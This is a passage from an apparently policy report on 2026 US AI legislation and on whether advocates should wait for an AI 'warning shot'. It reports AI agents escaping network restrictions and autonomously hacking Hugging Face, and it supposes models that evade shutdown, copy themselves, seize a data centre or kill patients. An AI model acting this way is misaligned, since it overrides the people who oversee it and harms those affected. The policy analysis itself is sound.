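| White House accord, September | Below 1 | Signed accord | No legal penalty for leaving |
| US–China dialogue, September | Below 1 | Political announcement | Limits nothing |

Illinois joined California and New York in regulating frontier safety by law. Representative Lori Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the federal FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte, would move regulation of frontier safety from all three states to the federal government. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, also proposed a form of oversight, in which private bodies approved by the state would certify developers, but only those that chose to apply.

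The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. A developer could ordinarily continue its work after a bad audit, but Crowell & Moring note that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an "emergency order" to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to have tools they could use earlier. This is a good objection because software can spread or act so fast that officials who wait until a catastrophe is imminent may have only hours to respond.

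It is similarly unclear when the AI Kill Switch Act would apply. Law360 says it would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems that officials think could cause catastrophic harm, while Crowell & Moring says the power would apply when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Officials could act as a precaution only if Law360's description is right.

Proposals on the top two rungs attracted more support than they had in 2023, although none came near a vote. Besides its ban on superintelligence, the Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until safeguards were in place. Perhaps more telling is a letter from Senator John Hickenlooper, a more moderate Democrat, which told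 the two candidates for Senate leader that Congress should "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" (Hickenlooper, 2026). The plan he wanted on the first day included outside evaluation and clear rules of accountability, but he asked Congress only to consider the ban.

Mild rules had Republican sponsors as well. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour to the Commerce Department within seven days. Its sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, presents it as compatible with helping AI flourish. In Congress, at least, the 2026 surge has so far repeated the pattern of 2023 on the third premise, with the broadest support going to rules that would not stop anything.

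### When a company pauses itself

Frontier AI companies imposed some of the longest delays on their own models. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around network restrictions. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

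Whether these pauses support the pivotal-moment argument depends on why the companies acted. A company that stops because its agents keep escaping has changed its mind about what it wants to build. OpenAI mostly gave this kind of reason in public. If a company stops because it fears a law or a hostile hearing, public attention has produced some restraint, but officeholders have not adopted any policy.

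Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, so it is more useful to ask who can end the pause. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart its training run in August. Anthropic withdrew two models in June in response to a government order and restored them once the Commerce Department lifted it. By this test, only the June withdrawal counts as political restraint.

An agreement among companies could also count if outsiders could verify it and companies faced consequences for breaking it. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This would help with verification, but neither promise specifies when training must stop. Only seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its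 pledge to pause.

Voluntary pauses might make a law less likely by satisfying people who would otherwise demand one. They could also make a law easier to write, because a company that has just paused a training run would struggle to convince a committee that stopping is impossible.

### The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill

A spy scandal moved legislation further than any other shock. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply China with restricted chips. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members,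 as Lau and colleagues recount.

Members of both parties had wanted tighter limits on chip exports for some time. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia and the White House then got it removed from that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In January 2026, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), Trump's AI adviser David Sacks endorsed criticism of another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, because it would limit the president's authority. A House committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

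Citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 3 December congressional leaders and the relevant chairs had agreed to include three bills in the new defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a version circulating in November as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would tighten limits on the machines that make them.

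This is the year's best evidence for the second premise. Within weeks of a scandal, leaders took up a kind of measure they had dropped a year earlier. The measure is also a form of restraint, because it would stop companies from making sales they want to make. In June, *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reported a remark by Simon MacDougall, an AI and privacy specialist, that the biggest event is not always the one that drives new regulation. The break-in at Hugging Face revealed more about the dangers of AI agents than the Huang affair did, but members of both parties already agreed about China and had bills ready.

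The success is weaker evidence about limits on American AI. Keeping chips from Chinese customers would do little to slow American laboratories and might leave them more chips. Trump, the most important veto holder, had also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so he already agreed on this point.

Critics think the limits will backfire. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares them to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears that Chinese companies will likewise build a chip industry that doesn't need the United States. China was already trying to do that, so it is unclear how much new limits would add to the effort. Congress didn't relax the satellite rule until about 14 years later,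 which shows that a hurried limit can last.

### The votes in the new Congress

The newly elected Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The table uses Lau and colleagues' count and assumes that every Democrat votes yes.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
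| House majority | 218 | 259 | 0 | None |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% of 44 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% of 173 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% of 44 |

The count leaves out three House seats, so the 31 could fall to 28 if Democrats hold them all. An override needs two-thirds of the members voting, so absences would lower the figures slightly. Defections matter more. If six Democratic senators from states that want data centres voted no, supporters would need 10 Republicans to end a filibuster and 17 to override a veto.

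Finding four Republican senators to support a bill should not be very hard, since Ted Cruz, John Kennedy and Josh Hawley had all shown interest in some form of AI safety rule by the autumn. It would be much harder to find eleven who would override a veto by the leader of their party. In practice, a restraint on frontier models needs Trump's consent or has to be part of a bill that would be too damaging for him to veto.

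Legislators have already assembled large majorities on issues close to AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protection against higher electricity costs from data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. That is more than the 67 votes needed to override a veto. But the vote was only to proceed with the bill, which concerns infrastructure and household electricity costs. A limit on training models would divide senators differently.

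A measure attached to the must-pass defence bill is harder to veto, because a president who objects to it would also have to veto military pay and everything else in the bill. In December 2025 this route produced a law limiting American investment in Chinese technology, as described in Mondaq's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime*. The route avoids a separate vote on each measure but gives more power to the few people who negotiate the final text, any of whom may be able to remove a section quietly. Negotiators dropped GAIN AI this way in 2025, along with an attempt to override state AI laws.

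Even must-pass bills can stall. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July because of disputes over military action against Iran and the level of spending. The next defence bill would normally pass in December 2027. Congress also has to fund the government by 1 October, but attaching a disputed AI rule to a spending bill would risk a shutdown.

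### Disputes over committees and state laws

Democrats disagreed on who should write an AI law. Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee with its own power and resources. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* reports that he promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that his plan would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make them liable for the risks they create. Schumer won on 1 December without saying whether he wanted a new committee.

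A new committee could give AI a permanent place on the agenda after public attention falls. But it would take time to set up and would compete with chairs who have their own bills. Some incoming House chairs lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). In the same interview, he said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

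The existing system is slow too. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft in June that would have gone to as many as eight House committees if they had filed it as one bill. They divided it up. As of September, bills had cleared the Science Committee, but none had reached the floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte told Saxena.

Preemption of state laws is the harder dispute because it is what the industry most wants in return for accepting federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how developers build models. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act then limited preemption to state laws on transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the election,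 Trahan proposed narrowing it further by letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might advance this version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new text is better for advocates of restraint, but it may well be harder to pass. A company that must still follow every strict state law gains less from a federal one, and Republicans who wanted a single national standard have less reason to vote for it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found that the choice of policy tool could turn a shared concern into a party-line dispute, and preemption could easily do that here.

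Meanwhile, the states moved in both directions. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version lacks many of the old safety and testing requirements. So a state weakened an oversight rule only weeks after Mythos made AI risk front-page news, which is some evidence against the fourth premise.

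In Utah, a frontier safety bill cleared a House committee without opposition but died after the White House called it "unfixable" in February. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Many things can decide a primary, but defying the White House on AI clearly didn't stop him from winning. He said at a debate that he would bring the bill back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

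### Leicht's forecast

In January, Leicht (2026) predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Congress would be deadlocked on AI until the midterms, because Democrats could get a better law afterwards and would rather campaign on the issue in the meantime. He expected a brief window for legislation to open soon after the new Congress met, when few legislators would still be content to do nothing. It would close around late 2027, when presidential candidates began to compete and had more to gain from arguing about AI than from settling the issue.

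He was right about the deadlock in Congress but less right that little else would happen in policy before the midterms. The White House considered compulsory vetting, the Commerce Department restricted two models and the president signed an accord. In January, when discussing preemption, he also thought there were no more bills like the defence bill that could carry an AI measure. But the annual defence bill has since returned, and its chip provisions may become law before his window opens.

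He assumed thin majorities, in which a few members who wanted to campaign on AI could wreck a compromise. The election changed that in the House, where Democrats can now lose about 40 votes and still pass a bill. The Senate has changed less, because supporters still need Republican votes there, and ambitious senators in both parties may prefer a political fight over AI to passing a law.

Leicht's prediction about the window can't be tested before 2027. It covers legislation in general, and he did not expect the result to be restraint. He imagined a bargain that gave each important group something, perhaps including preemption, a national security provision and rules on current harms. If Congress passes a reporting law next spring, he will have been right about the timing, but the pivotal-moment argument will still lack its third premise.

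He also thought that Trump would probably sign whatever Congress passed, because vetoing a rare agreement would embarrass JD Vance, the likely Republican candidate in 2028. The National Law Review is more doubtful because the administration has opposed binding safety rules, though it says the Republican defeat could make Trump reconsider.

### Is a window open?

Someone who thinks restraint is politically feasible can point to conditions that were missing in 2024. Democrats control the agenda in both chambers and need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Several detailed bills exist, one of which includes a power to stop a model. Frontier companies have said publicly that the industry should slow down, so they would find it awkward to fight every limit. The White House has shown twice, in its spring drafts and its 12 June order, that it will consider restraint when it sees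 a threat to security. Chip-export limits were defeated, then came close to enactment about a year later. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

The case against starts from the last time Schumer led a majority, when in 2023 he also treated AI as urgent, sought Republican partners and brought in the heads of the companies. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, list bills on election deception, high-risk AI and personal data that all failed despite support from both parties. They partly blame his decision to hold the main meetings in private. If so, public hearings might do better, but the private meetings can't explain why bills with support from both parties also failed under a Republican majority in 2026.

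Democrats may also be satisfied with investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) lists many inquiries that members have promised, and the new majority can begin these in January without the consent of Trump or any Republican. Subpoenas would get headlines and embarrass opponents. The investigations might uncover evidence for a later law, as Kefauver's hearings on drug companies did, but they would also let members show that they had acted. A Democrat who expects her party to win the presidency in 2028 has another reason to wait, because the party might then be able to pass a stricter law without facing a veto.

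The case for a window is fairly strong for incident reporting and outside audits, which both parties have sponsored and some large developers accept. It is weaker for an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, though not hopeless, since a bipartisan bill includes that power. There is no visible way to get a pause or a ban past Trump, and Democrats themselves haven't agreed to seek one. An early sign will be whether Obernolte's name is on the FRONTIER Act when Trahan reintroduces it. If she can't keep the Republican who helped write the bill, she will struggle to find four Republicans in the Senate to support it.

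## Whether to wait for a disaster

Some people who want strict limits on AI think they should mostly wait. If Congress and Trump won't accept a pause now, they could prepare a proposal and press for it once an accident has changed people's minds. Others with the same aim think this would waste the remaining time, and some find it immoral.

### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting has three premises:

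1. Governments rarely impose costly limits on an industry until something has gone visibly wrong.
2. An AI disaster short of catastrophe will probably happen while there is still time to act on it.
3. Demanding drastic limits before then achieves little and makes the people who demand them look like alarmists.

Therefore advocates should spend their effort now on drafts, contacts and their own credibility, and press for limits after the disaster.

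*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the first premise. It suggests that officials may be willing to discuss pauses and compulsory oversight only after a concrete incident, because they find it easier to respond to a failure than to a forecast. *Plans for warning shots / wake-up calls*, a discussion among activists, lists things to have ready, such as the names of key policymakers, credible signatories and a way to mobilise volunteers.

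People used to doubt the second premise because they expected a dangerous AI to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Supporters of waiting reply that companies replace their models every few months and that the models are good at some tasks and poor at others. A model with its own aims might therefore act too early and fail in public.

The best reply to the argument is that reformers who won after disasters had seldom waited for them. Copeland introduced his drug bill four years before the elixir deaths, and Kefauver had been holding hearings for more than two years when Americans learned about thalidomide. Because both had already been trying to pass legislation, they had sponsors, expert staff and a bill in Congress when the disasters came.

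It is also unclear what shock would be enough. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning shot as an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. One researcher told its author that he would change his mind if an AI took control of a data centre, but that would probably be too late. The post also cites a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. If evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, and many of them might still oppose a pause.

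Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular in practice, because people who say they are waiting for one mean whatever event would convince them. If an AI deceives someone and no harm follows, they can say nothing happened.

### Leicht on wake-up calls

Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that even a loud warning can produce a useless response. His example is the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that France strengthened as Germany rearmed in the 1930s. In 1940 the German army went round them. He thinks a plan that depends on a shock can fail in three ways.

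The shock may never come. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first to get past them may be well-funded groups, whose first attack could be enormous. Near misses seldom make national news. Job losses may be so gradual that no single month looks alarming.

People may also not realize that the shock involved AI. An AI-assisted cyberattack could look like the work of an unusually skilled gang, and a pathogen can spread much faster than investigators can trace it.

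Or people may recognise AI's part in a disaster but choose the wrong remedy. A faked video that caused a stock-market panic would probably lead to rules for online platforms. A wave of redundancies would bring unions and employers into the debate, many of whom distrust the people who work on frontier AI. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the related worry that people concerned about AI are watching for many different dangers, whereas Sputnik aroused a single fear that most Americans shared.

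Leicht concludes that advocates may never get a better opportunity than they have now. He also thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians then take positions that they later defend.

Events in 2026 count against parts of this argument. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, yet legislators cited it in a bill within weeks. The company also worked out within days that an AI agent was responsible, although OpenAI then came forward and identified the agents as its own, which a criminal gang using a downloaded model would not do. The claim about the first shock also looks too strong. The White House had opposed AI rules for more than a year before Claude Mythos led it to consider compulsory review, so at least some positions could still change.

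*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It argues that an AI people can stop must be much weaker than the superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so any clear disaster will probably involve a weak system. Companies could then blame the model's stupidity and say they need to build a smarter one.

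The supplement also draws a comparison with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component and could find the probable cause. AI developers can't trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause, so they mostly retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. If that is right, an accident should make people doubt that developers can fix the problem. But developers will usually say they have fixed it, and few outsiders will be able to check.

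### Elmore on persuasion

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to hoping for disasters because the purpose of her work is to prevent them, and because she thinks the hope makes people idle. She also argues that people interpret an event through what they already believe, so a disaster will not persuade anyone who has no idea what it means. Advocates can help people understand only by explaining the danger beforehand, which might also win limits without a disaster. She concludes that they should campaign for a pause now.

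She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has decided this would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

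One reply is that expecting a disaster is different from wanting one. A commenter on her post suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, which could include an election. He also thought that advocates who expect opinion to move in jumps should keep some proposals in reserve, make more cautious claims and build relationships before asking for anything.

The elixir deaths are a partial counterexample to Elmore's claim about interpretation. Newspapers had largely ignored the drug bill, so few people could have formed a theory of drug regulation beforehand. But doctors and the FDA quickly established what had killed the patients, and the FDA could say which power it lacked. Trusted investigators may therefore partly fill the role she gives to earlier persuasion. AI has no investigators with comparable standing, and the cause of an AI accident will often be harder to explain than a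 poisonous solvent.

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore argues that persuasion works, citing the change in opinion so far. She recalls AI safety experts telling her three years earlier that a pause was all but impossible and that talk of extinction was too strange for a mass movement. By June 2026 Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, was calling extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". This shows that views can change without a disaster, but not how much campaigners contributed. Claude Mythos also appeared during this period, and it might have changed more minds than any campaign did.

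### Krueger on politicians' own lives

David Krueger, a computer scientist who runs the organisation Evitable, thinks AI differs from the cases in which governments waited. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that Krueger spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and believes human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

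He argued in August 2026 that politicians could wait for an oil spill or a bad medicine before acting because their own lives were rarely at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there may be no smaller incident first. Politicians who realised this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war. He concludes that understanding the danger can lead politicians to act without a disaster, and that they can gain this understanding from public letters or from incidents that do little harm, such as the one at Hugging Face.

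Krueger's main precedent is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. But they responded by trying to build them. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one, and the research that followed led to the Manhattan Project. Talks on international control began only after Hiroshima, and the Baruch Plan failed. A leader who understands that a technology could kill him may still race to build it if he fears a rival will build it first.

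A commenter made a different objection, that most people's beliefs are partly emotional and change in response to vivid events, not abstract predictions. The commenter added that these events need not be real and suggested detailed scenarios, films or even a video game. There is some precedent. In October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded both that nuclear war must never happen and that the United States needed a deterrent, so his reaction to the film was compatible with more than one policy.

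The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Senator Hickenlooper asked Congress to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement although no AI had killed large numbers of people. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". He has heard the argument that AI could kill everyone and doesn't believe it. More explanation might not convince him, and Krueger's theory depends on convincing people with a veto.

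### What an effective warning shot needs

An analysis published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, whose authors want an immediate halt to frontier AI development, gives eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to useful action:

1. **Likely.** The event is plausible, given what people know now.
2. **Timely.** It happens while prevention is still possible.
3. **Visceral.** It makes a strong impression.
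4. **Sudden.** The harm arrives fast enough for people to experience it as a single moment.
5. **Unexpected.** It goes well beyond what its audience had thought plausible.
6. **Attributed to AI.** People believe AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. **Backlash.** It turns people against further AI development and doesn't make them want more AI.
8. **Response available.** Well-placed advocates have a legitimate proposal ready.

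The analysis applies the first seven to several kinds of event and leaves out the last, which depends little on the event itself.

A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But people probably wouldn't attribute it to AI, because the pathogen might look natural and the AI's developer might have no record of the conversations. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, since AI would probably help with the medical response. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while its development continued.

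Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash. Armies have adopted AI gradually and partly in secret, and a government that sees its advantages will want more. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd would frighten people, but they might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than AI. Ukraine's robots are popular because they replace soldiers who might have died.

People would react viscerally to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure if it disrupted their daily lives. In 2021, criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, and drivers queued for petrol even though the attack never reached the pipeline's controls. In 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little impression outside the security community. Cyberattacks are now so familiar that another might surprise few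 people, and the most likely reaction would be to use more AI for defence.

The authors conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. But some of their criteria for such a warning shot look helpful rather than necessary. The Nvidia scandal advanced limits on chip exports without hurting anyone, and an Australian premier had publicly predicted a massacre in Tasmania years before Port Arthur. The risk of backlash has better historical support, since Sputnik was sudden and alarming and led to a race.

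### Grading the attack on Hugging Face

The grades below apply the LessWrong analysis's criteria to the Hugging Face attack, which the analysis itself doesn't grade. Several of them are debatable.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Probably pass | Governments could still act |
| Visceral | Fail | Nobody was hurt and no essential service stopped |
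| Sudden | Pass | It lasted a few days |
| Unexpected | Pass | The victim had seen nothing like it |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | Victim and developer both blamed AI agents |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Many people wanted AI to slow down, but officials also urged better defences |
| Response available | Partly | Bills existed, but none was close to passing |

The attack alarmed specialists much more than anyone else. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns* describes more than 17,000 events in the log of the attacker's actions, a figure that means little to most voters. The attack seems to fit the category that *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls "deviation", for events whose harm falls below the threshold American agencies use for a national-level event.

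Attribution went unusually well. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face blamed an AI agent, in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*. By September, PBS News was explaining such agents to a general audience in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). OpenAI itself called the episode a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). But the outside investigators made some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data, so they might have learned much less from an uncooperative company.

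Backlash is the hardest criterion to grade. Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. If the victim doesn't ask for new limits, opponents of regulation have an easy answer to anyone who does. Dagens PS's *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren* reports that the British government urged organisations to strengthen their defences. An engineer quoted in Magyar Nemzet's *Lehull a lepel* (2026) also preferred better defences to a ban.

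The public was more favourable to restraint. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a September poll in which 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. The attack can't account for all of this support, because 69 percent had also followed the news that AI companies themselves wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

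As reported, the AI Kill Switch Act might not have let officials shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though that attack inspired it. According to АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), a Russian news report, officials could order a shutdown after a loss of control that involved at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in damage, or a model's attempt to conceal its shutdown mechanisms. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and probably cost far less than $100 million.

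### What to do before a shock

The four positions imply different uses of the same staff and money.

| Position | Main effort now | Held back until a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and wait | Drafts, contacts, credibility | Public demands for a pause |
| Leicht | Alliances, ways to trace harm to AI, bills that could pass today | Little |
| Elmore | Public persuasion in favour of a pause | Nothing |
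| Krueger | Explaining the danger to officials and voters | Nothing |

How to divide effort between preparation and persuasion depends on how likely a useful shock is and whether persuasion still helps after one. In this invented example, an organisation can spend a year on either.

| Year spent on | Chance of a strict law without a shock | Chance after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 10% |
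| Preparation | 2% | 30% |
| Persuasion | 5% | 20% |

Preparation does 10 points better than persuasion if a shock comes and 3 points worse if it doesn't, so it is the better choice only if a shock is more than about 23 percent likely (3/13). If persuasion made no difference after a shock, contrary to what Elmore thinks, the threshold would fall to about 13 percent (3/23). If people failed to recognise half of all shocks as AI disasters, as Leicht fears they might, the threshold would rise to about 46 percent. Someone who expects several serious incidents in the next few years could accept all these numbers and still prefer preparation.

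Some preparations make sense under all four positions. The most useful is probably being able to find out quickly whether AI caused a harm, which Leicht recommends to anyone who counts on a shock. Wider reporting duties would help, since Herbosch doubts that European law will cover every future incident. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, so its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring early indicators. Such monitoring would also give Elmore and Krueger better evidence for persuading people before a disaster.

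Advocates could also test draft laws against past incidents. Such a test would have exposed the problem with the AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds. Officials could also prepare through regular meetings to assess plausible scenarios and decide how to reduce the risks, as a former head of the American cybersecurity agency proposes in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. She says the meetings would need no new agency or statute.

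Finally, advocates could ask legislators to say in advance which events would justify which measures. This would partly answer Gwern's complaint, because a legislator who had named an event could not so easily decide afterwards that it didn't count. For example, if she had said that an AI agent hacking into a hospital during a test would justify a power to block releases, and this then happened, she would find it harder to respond with only a hearing. If she refused to name any event, advocates would learn that waiting for one was unlikely to win her vote.
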